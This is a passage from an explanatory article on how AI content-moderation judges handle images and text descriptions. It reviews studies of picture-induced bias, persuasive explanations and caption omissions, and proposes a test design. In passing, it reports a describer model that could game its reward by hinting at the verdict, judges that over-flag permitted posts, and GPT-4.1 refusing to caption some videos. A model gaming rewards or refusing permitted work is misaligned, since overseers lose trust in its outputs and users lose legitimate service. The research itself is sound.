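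Their text-only results show how much context alone can matter. GPT-4o mini always put human interests first when the choice was to sacrifice an android to save a person, but never when it had to kill another android to get information that would keep people safe. Experiments with images therefore need a caption mode like the one Yang and colleagues used. Without it, the effect of a different story could be mistaken for the effect of seeing an image.

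### Pictures the judge should ignore

More recently, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a picture affects an AI judge that has been told to disregard it. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, they gave 13 models sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket", which can mean died or literally kicked a bucket, and had the models label how each sentence used the phrase. Each sentence came with a picture of the correct meaning, a picture of the wrong meaning, or no picture.

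Adding the correct picture changed 20.5% of the models' labels, and adding the wrong one changed 19.4%. Only 37% of the labels that differed between the two pictures moved towards the meaning shown. The presence of a picture therefore had more effect than its content. Mock jurors showed a similar pattern, since most of the rise in their convictions came from seeing any photographs at all. But the photographs moved jurors towards conviction, while the pictures did not bring the models' labels closer to those of human annotators. Agreement stayed at about 54% with or without a picture.

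Some of those changes would happen after any edit to the prompt. Deleting the instruction to ignore the picture, while leaving the picture in place, changed 11.6% of labels. For GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models tested, this edit changed 7.7% of labels and adding a picture changed 9% to 10%, so the picture made little extra difference. Even so, a platform that measured only overall accuracy would miss that two posts with the same text could get different rulings because one came with an irrelevant picture.

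Whether a picture helps a model may depend on the question. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found that real images improved models' ratings of concrete words, which name things one can see, but worsened their ratings of abstract words. People doing a matched version of the task showed no comparable harm. Content rules use both kinds of term. A photograph can show whether there is an "exposed wound", but it is much less direct evidence of whether somebody posted it "to shock".

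### Judges that barely use the picture

The experiments so far suggest that showing a judge an image can do harm. A second group of experiments, mostly on AI models that grade other models' answers, suggests that judges pay too little attention to images.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, both with and without the image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people's choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On another, removing the image lowered its agreement from 61.1% to 57.9%.

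The judges were mostly choosing the more informative answer. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says the picture doesn't show it, while the other invents a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge prefers the invented name, even though the same model, when asked directly, says the name is not visible. Across the models, accuracy was 40.6 to 59.0 percentage points lower when the more informative answer was the wrong choice. Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias.

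The problem was hard to see in the original benchmark because people preferred the more informative answer in 68% of its cases. A judge that always chose that answer, without looking at the image, would have slightly outscored GPT-4o. When Zou and colleagues balanced these cases with ones where people preferred the less informative answer, accuracy fell to around 55%.

A remedy called BIRCH has the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image, then compare the original answers with the corrected text. BIRCH reduced the bias by up to 17% and improved performance by up to 9.8%.

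Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 models on 1,804 samples. A judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after the researchers had tampered with the question or the image in one of nine ways. Some changes should lower the score, such as replacing the image with a black rectangle. For these, the researchers calculated how much of the possible drop took place:

sensitivity = (original score − new score) ÷ (original score − 1)

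If an answer scored 9 with the real image and 5 with a black one, the sensitivity is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Increases in the score count as zero. The averages varied enormously between models:

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Question and image both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
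| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.1 would typically have lowered a score of 9 to about 7.5 when the image was blacked out. It did much the same when it had neither an image nor a question, and so couldn't know what the answer was about. A judge might give a score anyway because the instructions require a number, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three models with an option to decline. The models declined 7% to 26% of the time, but the overall pattern remained.

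The researchers also tried prompting the judge to examine the question, the image and the answer separately before scoring. Combined reliability scores rose modestly, from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for a Qwen3-VL model.

These results show that some AI judges do take pictures into account. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always noticed when an image didn't belong with the answer, but GPT-5.1, a strong model in other respects, often didn't react.

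### Seeing correctly and judging wrongly

An AI judge could overlook a false claim about an image because it can't detect the relevant details well enough, or because it gives more weight to the text than to what it detects in the image. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these explanations. They changed only the visual facts in a correct answer, such as an object's colour or the number of objects, and left the reasoning equally fluent. Then they asked AI judges to compare the altered answer with the original.

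Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 30.5% of the comparisons wrong, and Flex-Judge, a specialised judge, got 23.5% wrong. In more than half of those errors, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly about the image, so it had the right information but didn't use it to judge.

To fix this, they trained a judge to rank correct answers above answers with visual errors, and those above answers with both visual and reasoning errors. This cut the error rate to 14.3%. Both original judges were small, so their starting error rates are probably a poor guide to how often the strongest models err.

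Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed 14 judges an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. The answer came either alone or with an explanation supporting it. These are the average acceptance rates:

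| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| A plain justification | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The plain justification reduced how often the judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and the step-by-step reasoning reduced it by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion with 41 techniques worked no better.

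Because the researchers knew which answers were correct, they could separate a criterion shift from a change in discriminability. They used two standard measures from signal detection theory, the statistical study of yes-or-no decisions:

discriminability = z(correct answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

criterion = −½ × [z(correct answers accepted) + z(wrong answers accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means a judge accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages in the table, the criterion moves from −0.46 to −0.84 with a plain justification, while discriminability goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues did this calculation for each judge and found the same pattern, a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discriminability.

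This is the best example in these experiments of the criterion shift that Lempert described in jurors, although here words cause the shift, and it makes the judges accept more answers. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which nearly offset the extra wrong ones.

The effect of an explanation depended on its content. Generic text with no information about the case made the judges slightly less likely to accept answers, and an explanation from another case made them much less likely to do so. The judges still used the images, since replacing them with blanks usually reduced discriminability.

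Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from accepting a wrong one. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but they rejected only 84% of deliberately wrong answers given without an explanation and 77% of those given with a persuasive one. In a separate test, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. The rate fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named.

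Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions. Explanations made them reject more wrong answers on the main set, though they misled Luna on another dataset. The best remedies Cai and colleagues tried were telling the judge to be conservative and making it answer the question itself first. Compared with explanations alone, these increased the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13%, respectively. The benefit depended heavily on the model. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for one judge and lowered it by a point for another.

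### Moral ratings and the evidence behind them

Most of these experiments concern factual questions, such as how many objects are in a picture. Content rules often require a moral or social judgment, in which the picture changes what the words mean. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected 21,977 descriptions of actions, each paired with one of 8,444 AI-generated images. People rated how acceptable each action was on a five-point scale, then said whether their rating depended on the text, the image or both.

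In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The picture shows a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral, although it sounds risky from the text alone. They attributed 47% of all their ratings to the image, 35% to both the image and the text, and 18% to the text alone.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of actions that shared an image and whose average human ratings differed by at least a point. The models ordered 53% to 62% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Individual human raters scored 72% when compared with the other two raters of the same action.

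The models' explanations also relied on different evidence than people did. A separate AI model read each explanation and decided whether the rating would still make sense without the image or without the text. In cases where people had relied at least partly on the image, between 54% and 79% of the explanations rested on the text alone or on no clear evidence, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest figure, although it almost never invented visual details. Many explanations described the image accurately and then gave a rating that didn't depend on it.

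The model that classified the explanations agreed with human checkers only 71.5% of the time, so Park, Deng and colleagues also tested the ratings directly. When an explanation seemed to depend on the image, they replaced the image with a grey patch and found that the rating often stayed the same. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably improve their ordering of the actions. The researchers leave better training methods to future work.

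The comparison with people also has a weakness, because people can be wrong about what influenced them. The students in the experiment by Douglas and colleagues barely noticed that photographs had affected their verdicts. A stronger test would also hide the image from some of the human raters and check whether seeing it changes ratings as much as the raters' reports imply.

### When the text and the picture compete

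The experiment by Yang and colleagues seems to support withholding the image, since models made more sensible choices from text. But the grading experiments suggest that a judge given a persuasive text will neglect what the image shows, which is a reason to worry about relying on text.

Both could be true if many current models use text more reliably than pictures. The models use facts poorly when those facts appear only in the picture, and they tend to follow the text when it disagrees with the picture.

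If so, an accurate and complete description may well improve an AI judge's decisions, but a misleading one is dangerous even if the judge also has the image. Suppose a describer writes that a man is bleeding after an attack, but the picture shows film lights behind him. A judge with only the description can't discover the mistake. Seeing the image makes it possible, but the judges that Cai and colleagues tested had the image and still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that came with a plausible explanation.

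A neutral description should be less of a problem than an explanation written to support an answer. In *MM-JudgeBias*, adding a detailed and accurate caption moved the average judge's score by about 14% of the largest possible change, and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 8%. A describer that must choose a category of harm and then list everything harmful in the picture writes something much closer to an argument.

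BIRCH offers a way to combine the two approaches. To keep the judge from neglecting the image, it has the judge describe in text what the image shows. The judge writes this description while checking specific claims against the image, whereas an ordinary describer may not know which details are in dispute.

### Unpleasant pictures and the missing test of gore

None of these experiments varied how upsetting the image was. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, came closest. They showed the model a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant picture, such as beautiful scenery, a wall or garbage, before an unrelated moral choice, so the picture gave the model no good reason to choose differently.

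The researchers tested pictures on three small models. In dilemmas without a clear answer, the pictures changed the probability of choosing an option by about 7 to 17 percentage points on average. When the answer was obvious, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, models were least likely to choose the right option after an unpleasant picture. The pictures generally had weaker effects than short emotional texts. In tests with the texts, telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

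This is some evidence that a picture's emotional tone can affect a model's choices when the facts stay the same. But it can't show how gore affects those choices, because Shaw and colleagues excluded all pictures of people and animals to avoid graphic images. They also didn't test whether more intense pictures had larger effects.

No published experiment appears to have compared the verdicts an AI judge gives when shown graphic versus neutral images of the same event, with the relevant facts held constant. Psychologists have been making roughly this comparison with mock jurors since at least 2006.

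The experiment with unpleasant pictures also measured what a model would do in a situation, while a content judge has to decide whether somebody else has done something wrong. Shaw and colleagues did find that reading unpleasant texts made models more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong, but they did not repeat that test with pictures.

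## What human and AI content reviewers are shown

Companies that review online posts sometimes blur graphic images or remove the colour to protect their human reviewers. Some Japanese courts show lay judges drawings and black-and-white prints for the same reason.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring in live content review at Google, with measurements before and after the change. Reviewers could switch a grey image back to colour, or hover over a blurred one to see the original. According to Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, greyscale improved the reviewers' mood, and they still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blurring irritated them. The most violent images are probably also the easiest to recognise, so this is weak evidence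 about how well reviewers judge borderline images in greyscale.

Das and colleagues then ran their own experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sorted nine images into categories such as pornography, gore and safe content, using one of six designs. The percentages in the last column are consistent with groups of roughly 30 to 40 workers.

| How workers saw the images | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained by the work |
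|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur, adjustable with a slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, clicking clears a small area for good | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hovering clears a small area briefly | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Fixed blur made workers less accurate. The three adjustable designs did not differ significantly from no blur in accuracy or speed, although with groups this small, a loss of a few points could easily go undetected. Workers who hovered were significantly less exhausted than those who saw unblurred images, and workers with the slider reported significantly better positive mood. Negative mood barely differed between designs. Das and colleagues recommend the hover design.

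The researchers had removed ambiguous images beforehand and gave workers no detailed policy. The experiment therefore shows that people can tell gore from pornography through a small moving window, but not that they could use it to tell a news photograph from one posted as a boast.

These researchers were trying to protect reviewers, not to make decisions fairer. Das and colleagues knew the right category for each image, so they could have tested for a criterion shift. If workers who saw unblurred images had wrongly labeled more safe images as graphic, the gore might have been making them harsher. But the published accuracy scores combine all the categories, so they don't show whether this happened.

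AI may take over much of this work. Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules over the next few years. The company still plans to employ human reviewers, but San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* quotes it as saying that technology is better suited to "repetitive reviews of graphic content". If a model reviews an image instead of a person, the case for softening the image depends mainly on whether that improves the model's decisions.

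### Three ways to give an AI judge an image

The simplest method is a classifier, which turns an image into scores for a fixed list of categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free one with 13 categories. It scores images for six of them, including violence, graphic violence and self-harm, but scores only text for the other seven, which include hate and harassment. A developer can use it to detect that a picture is gory, but not that the picture is part of a hateful message. The published performance figures cover only text.

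A vision-language model can instead read a written policy alongside the image. OpenAI uses such a model to check both the pictures people upload to its image generator and those the generator produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For violence and gore, the better of two new generators produced a safe image 83.1% of the time, the safeguards blocked 16.3% of attempts, and 0.64% ended with a forbidden image reaching the user. These figures don't measure how often the safeguards would block a harmless picture, such as one of a nurse treating a wound.

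*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) is a compact vision-language model that returns safety labels and can explain them briefly on request. Other developers can supply their own rules to it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that models of this general kind outperformed the moderation systems that platforms currently use, though it did not test video or audio.

The third method is to pass a description to a text model, as Ahmed and colleagues did with advertisements at Meta. *UNIVID*, from the technology company ByteDance, describes a system that combines the second and third methods. Its captioning model describes every video at a cost of about $180 per million, compared with $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system uses the captions to pick out risky videos and to look up similar past violations. But the model that makes the final decision also receives frames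 from the video, its title, any speech and on-screen text, and the poster's nickname and profile.

### What descriptions lose and gain

Ahmed and colleagues directly compared raw content with descriptions, using about 2,000 advertisements that specialists had labelled as misleading or legitimate. The percentages are weighted by how common each kind of advertisement is.

| What the researchers trained | What the judge received | Legitimate ads cleared | Misleading ads caught |
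|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Raw content | 52.4% | 96.7% |
| Nothing | Summaries | 51.7% | 97.8% |
| The judge | Raw content | 73.9% | 93.4% |
| The judge | Summaries | 73.1% | 92.9% |
| The judge and the describer | Summaries | 80.5% | 93.3% |

With similar training, replacing the raw content with summaries made almost no difference. When the describer was trained too, the judge got better at telling legitimate advertisements from misleading ones: it cleared more of the legitimate ones and caught about as many of the misleading ones. But the summaries may not be the reason, because this system also had three rounds of training and extra synthetic examples. After two rounds, it cleared only 69.1% of the legitimate advertisements.

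Rewarding the describer when the judge reaches the correct verdict also carries a risk, because the describer can earn the reward by hinting at the verdict instead of describing the advertisement. Ahmed and colleagues instructed the describer not to decide the case. They considered adding a reward for faithfulness, but thought a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour was enough.

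Unlike misleading advertisements, violent videos often depend on a small visual detail. To measure what captions omit, the ByteDance researchers split accurate descriptions of rule-breaking videos into separate events and counted how many appeared in each model's caption of up to 150 words.

| Captioning model | Rule-breaking events mentioned | Other events mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 32.8% |
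| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1% | 42.5% |
| UNIVID-7B | 54.3% | 32.4% |

GPT-4.1 scored poorly partly because it sometimes refused to write a caption. Gemini's score may be too high because Gemini also extracted the events and graded the captions. Newer models would probably omit less.

All three models mentioned rule-breaking events more often than other events, and the gap was widest for the model ByteDance had trained for moderation. The instructions told the models to watch for details that might break the rules. They also prohibited descriptions of feelings or atmosphere, which should have made the captions less vivid. But a plain caption can still be one-sided if it includes the blood and leaves out the film lights. Many of the omitted events were probably irrelevant, so the table can't show how often an omission would have changed a ruling.

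### Memes whose meaning depends on the picture

Hateful memes are a harder test for descriptions, because harmless words and a harmless picture can be hateful together. Facebook built a set of memes to test for this. *Caption Enriched Samples for Improving Hateful Memes Detection* (2021) explains that the set includes "benign confounders", in which the words stay the same but a different picture changes whether the meme is judged hateful.

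*Pro-Cap* (2023) replaced the pictures with captions. The describer wrote a general caption and then answered questions about groups that hateful memes often target, such as the race, gender and religion of the people shown. These are the accuracy figures by input, on Facebook's memes and two other sets:

| Input | Facebook's memes | Memes about women | Memes about Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meme's words | 57.1% | 67.4% | 75.7% |
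| The picture | 52.3% | 64.2% | 73.1% |
| Words and picture (ALBEF, a strong model at the time) | 70.6% | 72.8% | 81.0% |
| Words and a general caption | 70.1% | 72.8% | 80.1% |
| Words, a general caption and answers to the questions | 72.3% | 73.1% | 83.3% |

Half of the Facebook memes in the test were hateful, and a model that saw only the picture did little better than guessing. A general caption was about as useful as the picture, and the targeted questions helped further on two of the three sets.

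One meme in *Pro-Cap* shows a couple hugging, with text saying, in effect, that she is his wife, not his daughter. The general caption described a father hugging his daughter, and the AI judge labeled the meme not hateful. When answers to questions about the image described a Muslim man and woman, the AI judge correctly labeled the meme hateful.

But the questions also produced mistakes. In another meme, the general caption mentioned two women in wedding dresses kissing, but the answer about gender described a woman kissing a man, and the judge missed an attack on gay people. When the describer had to name the religion of a bearded man laughing in the woods, it called him a Muslim, and the judge condemned a harmless meme. Asking about someone's religion encourages an answer even if the picture doesn't show it, much as a leading question can suggest an answer to a witness.

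The models in that experiment are very old by AI standards, and later results are mixed. In *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), accuracy was higher with pictures alone (80.3%) than with words alone (74.1%), and a vision-language model trained on the task reached 83.9%. *MemeTAG* (2026) found that GPT-4o did best when it received the image, the words and a set of descriptive tags together. That result fits the evidence from image-reading judges that many models use facts more reliably when somebody also states them in words.

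Captions are less useful when the danger is in a small detail. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested whether AI assistants notice everyday dangers in pictures. Replacing the pictures with captions did not help two small models and helped a third model by only about 5%. Earlier studies had found that models behave more safely with captions. The paper's explanation is that the dangers in its pictures often lie in fine visual details that captions don't fully capture.

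### Checking one condition at a time

If a describer or judge tends to miss details, an engineer can ask about each detail separately. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, built a judge that works this way. One of their rules forbids pictures of people or animals with bloody injuries that seem about to kill them. Their method splits it into conditions:

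(a person is visible or an animal is visible) and (the body has visible, bloody injuries) and (the injuries seem about to cause death)

An image breaks the rule only if it meets every condition. A picture of a man with a bloody nose meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it doesn't break the rule. When Wang and colleagues gave a model the whole rule at once, it often reacted to the blood and overlooked the rest.

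To correct for how the model would answer without the image, they also asked about each condition with and without it and compared the probability of a "yes". The condition counted as met if the image raised that probability a lot, and as not met if the image lowered it enough. For unclear cases, the method could repeat the question with the central object removed from the picture. This helps with misleading background details, such as blood on the ground that had led one model to report a slit throat. If the answer was still unclear, the model reasoned at length.

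On about 1,400 images, half of them violations and half borderline but permitted, the largest model was 94.8% accurate with this method and caught 95.9% of violations. When it received all the rules at once, it was 85.5% accurate and caught 79.7% of violations. The models are old, and newer ones may need less help with long rules.

The wording of a rule also affected accuracy, which was 74% for a rule against people in swimwear spreading their legs "in a suggestive way" and 98% when the rule specified an angle of more than 90 degrees. The comparison isn't exact, because Wang and colleagues made a separate set of images for each rule. The rules also differ in what they forbid, since the second prohibits a gymnast's split and permits a suggestive pose at 80 degrees. Some policies depend on motive, and replacing motive with something measurable can lead a judge to enforce the wrong rule more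 consistently.

### A wounded man on a road

Suppose a platform permits pictures of a wounded person in reports about a war, but removes them if whoever posts them took part in the attack or is celebrating it. Two posts each show a soldier beside a man lying on a road with a bleeding leg. One has a news agency's logo in the corner and a caption giving the town and date. In the other, the soldier is giving the camera a thumbs-up, and the caption reads "Got him before breakfast".

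To apply the rule, an AI judge needs to know whether a real person is hurt, who posted the picture, what the poster wrote, and whether anybody is celebrating. The wound is evidence of only the first. It looks the same in both posts, so it is almost no help in deciding whether a post is a boast (in Lempert's terms, its likelihood ratio is about 1). A classifier that scores only graphic violence would treat the two posts much the same.

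A describer might write: "A man with a bleeding leg lies on a road. A soldier stands beside him." This is true of both posts. A judge that read nothing else would have to rule the same way on each, and would get one of them wrong. Here is how leaving out a single detail could reverse the ruling in variations on these posts:

| Post | Detail left out | Correct ruling | Likely ruling without the detail |
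|---|---|---|---|
| A boast with no gesture | The caption "Got him before breakfast" | Remove | Permit, as a scene from a war |
| A boast with no caption | The soldier's thumbs-up | Remove | Permit, as a scene from a war |
| A news photograph taken from among the attackers | The agency's logo | Permit | Remove, as the attackers' own picture |

None of these details is conclusive on its own. A news agency might publish the thumbs-up photograph as evidence of a war crime, in which case the soldier is celebrating but the agency is not. An attacker might copy an agency's photograph, logo included, and add a boast. The describer has to report every relevant detail, and the judge has to work out whose attitude each one shows.

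ByteDance's final model would receive the title, the poster's nickname and profile, and perhaps the lettering in the logo. It would have to detect the thumbs-up from the frames. The company's caption test would not reveal that a caption had omitted the logo, because the test's definition of an event requires an action or motion.

Targeted questions would help. An engineer could have the describer copy out any words or logos and state what each person is doing with their hands and face. The describer should also be allowed to answer "can't tell", so that it doesn't invent a gesture as the *Pro-Cap* describer invented a religion.

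### When the right answer is a reviewer's opinion

All of these accuracy figures depend on someone's judgment of the right ruling. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, specialists corrected the test labels, and a larger AI model supplied most of the training labels. OpenAI warns that the automated labels in its test of image safeguards may contain errors. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), leading multimodal models still did not fully solve a test of 354 memes, but some answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements about what is harmful.

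A bias that reviewers share is a much worse problem than random mistakes in their labels, which more reviewers can outvote. Suppose 100 posts contain graphic but permitted war reporting, and the gore leads human reviewers to label 15 of them as violations. An AI judge that saw the images and learned to copy the reviewers would match all 100 labels, while one that read descriptions instead and correctly permitted every post would match only 85. The platform would conclude that its AI judge needs to see the images, even though seeing them only helped it repeat the reviewers' mistakes. Adding more reviewers wouldn't help if the gore affected them in the same way.

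The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If reviewers label posts from descriptions, an AI judge that permits the picture after seeing the agency's logo will appear wrong.

Results from working systems are also hard to interpret because companies change many things at once. ByteDance reports that, in simulated production tests, its new system cut the share of views going to missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146%. Its "overkill rate", a measure of excessive enforcement, fell from 35.4% to 22.3%. But the company had also replaced more than 1,000 separate models, retrained the final judge and added a library of past violations. Nobody can tell from the totals how much the captions contributed, or whether the final judge would have done better or worse without the frames.

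Wang and colleagues partly avoided relying on reviewers' opinions by generating images to fit or narrowly miss each rule, then discarding those that did not match. This works for a visible injury but not for a boast, because nobody posted the generated image, so there is no motive to check the ruling against.

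## How to test images against descriptions

To find out whether an AI judge should see images, an engineer can give it the same posts in different forms and compare its rulings with the right answers. The experiment described here uses 1,000 posts that break a rule, 1,000 that the rule permits, and 500 pairs of images that differ only in gore. It extends Yang and colleagues' comparison of text, captions and images, which used dilemmas with no agreed right answers.

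### The rule and the right answers

The test needs a rule under which gore alone doesn't decide the ruling. One rule in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* forbids photographs of severe gore, major bleeding wounds and even extreme nosebleeds, so a judge that flags bloody pictures under it is just applying the rule. A better choice is the rule about the wounded man on the road, which permits pictures of wounded people in war reports but requires their removal if the poster took part in the attack or is celebrating it.

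A panel decides the correct ruling for each post before any model judges it. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a good template and uses the published policies of platforms such as YouTube and Reddit. Two experts independently split each policy into its smallest testable conditions, and a third resolved their disagreements. Experts then marked which conditions each post met, using only evidence in the post, and removed cases that were still ambiguous after review. They labelled a post undecidable if missing context, such as the poster's purpose, could change the ruling.

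The test should include a separate set of posts that can't be decided from the text, the image or the two together, where the right answer is "can't tell". Leaving them out would make the test easier than real content review. GPT-5.4 scored only 11% on these posts, so the judge may well rule on posts when it shouldn't.

The panel has to see the original images, or it will miss whatever the descriptions leave out. But gore might sway the panel too. To limit this, panel members can record facts instead of making rulings, such as whether anyone in the picture is celebrating, and a fixed formula can turn the facts into a ruling. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) produced its labels this way, although it used three AI models to record the facts. A panel member disgusted by a wound could still misread a soldier's expression, but has less opportunity to act on that disgust than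 someone deciding whether to remove the post.

### Six versions of each post

| Version | What the judge receives | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | The picture as posted | Whether seeing the picture changes rulings |
| Softened image | A greyscale or blurred copy | Whether softening removes a bias or useful detail |
| Plain description | A flat account of what the picture shows | How well the judge does without the picture |
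| Vivid description | The same facts in striking language | Whether vividness matters without a picture |
| Checklist | Answers to factual questions drawn from the policy | Whether asking about relevant details helps |
| Image and description | The original picture and the plain description | Whether the judge was failing to read facts from the picture |

Each version comes with the post's own caption and account name, and the judge always gets the same policy and instructions, because even small differences in instructions can affect its judgments. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different standing instructions. Every model refused more readily when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, but the instructions had much smaller and less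 consistent effects on how well the models distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones. If only the instructions for images included an extra warning about violence, that warning could cause a criterion shift that the engineer would mistakenly attribute to the images.

The vivid description is the hardest to write because it must state the same facts as the plain one. A plain version might read, "A man lies on a road, bleeding heavily from a deep cut in his thigh. A soldier beside him gives a thumbs-up." A vivid version might read, "Blood pours from a deep gash in the thigh of a man sprawled on a road, while the soldier beside him gives a thumbs-up." Saying that the man was screaming would add a fact, and the comparison would no longer isolate vividness. Someone should list the facts in both versions and check that they match.

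The descriptions should also come from different sources, including the judge itself, a second model and a person. If the judge does worse with its own description than with the image, it probably left out something useful. A second model may miss different things, or may refuse to describe violence at all. A person's descriptions show how much of the drop in performance comes from the models' writing and how much from replacing images with words. Describing thousands of violent pictures is unpleasant work, so a random sample of 400 posts is a reasonable compromise.

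This makes about 16,400 rulings if only the plain description varies by describer and the greyscale and blurred copies count separately. The engineer should collect every ruling twice to measure how often the judge's ruling changes on the same input.

### Pairs that differ only in gore

Comparing an image with a description can't isolate the effect of gore, because the two also differ in detail and format. The edited image pairs isolate that effect for an AI judge, as neutral photographs did for mock jurors. Each pair shows the same scene with and without a visible wound or blood, and the correct ruling is the same for both.

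*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) describes a way to make edited pairs. A language model writes a short editing instruction, an image editor carries it out, and a vision-language model answers about five yes-or-no questions to check that the right things changed and nothing else did. In the study, 72% of the edits failed this check and people rejected 23% of those that passed, leaving about 22 usable images per 100 attempts. At that rate, 500 pairs would take about 2,300 attempts, though newer image editors should need fewer.

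Their edits were meant to change the correct ruling, but these edits must not change it. Panel members should therefore check both versions, and the engineer should drop any pair whose correct rulings differ. Removing a wound to make an image less gory can also remove evidence. For example, if the rule applies only to real injuries, an uninjured leg might suggest that the scene was staged.

Removing blood from real pictures is better than adding it. Helbling and colleagues found that turning unsafe images into safe ones gave more realistic results than the reverse. But then only the cleaner version has been retouched, and the judge might react to traces of the editing. One precaution is to have the editor repaint the same area in both versions, keeping the blood in one. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) adds the precaution of copying everything outside the edited area from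 a single picture, so that the two versions match exactly there. In that study, the edited area typically covered less than 3% of the image.

### Scoring the rulings

A hit is a rule-breaking post that the judge flags, and a false alarm is a permitted post that it flags. The two measures from signal detection theory are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

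The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means better discriminability, and a lower c means the judge flags posts more readily. If a rate is 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of posts before calculating the rates.

Suppose the judge flags 780 of the 1,000 rule-breaking posts and 80 of the 1,000 permitted ones when it reads descriptions. Then z(0.78) is 0.77 and z(0.08) is −1.41, so d′ is 0.77 + 1.41 = 2.18 and c is −½ × (0.77 − 1.41) = 0.32. Here are two possible results for images:

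| What the judge receives | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 780 | 80 | 85% | 2.18 | 0.32 |
| Images, if they make it harsher | 900 | 200 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Images, if they add information | 900 | 80 | 91% | 2.69 | 0.06 |

The judge that sees the images is exactly as accurate as the one that reads descriptions, because it catches 120 more violations but also wrongly flags 120 more permitted posts. Since c fell by 0.54 and d′ barely changed, the images made the judge more likely to flag posts without making it better at distinguishing violations from permitted posts.

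With 1,000 posts of each kind, the margin of error for a difference in d′ is roughly 0.2, so a drop from 2.18 to 2.12 could easily be chance. A rise to 2.69 could not. (Because the judge rules on the same posts each time, the true margin is probably somewhat smaller.)

The equal accuracy also depends on having equal numbers of rule-breaking and permitted posts. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rule, 100,000 posts would include 1,000 violations. The judge that reads descriptions would wrongly flag 7,920 permitted posts, and the harsher judge would wrongly flag 19,800. For each extra violation it caught, the harsher judge would wrongly flag 99 more permitted posts.

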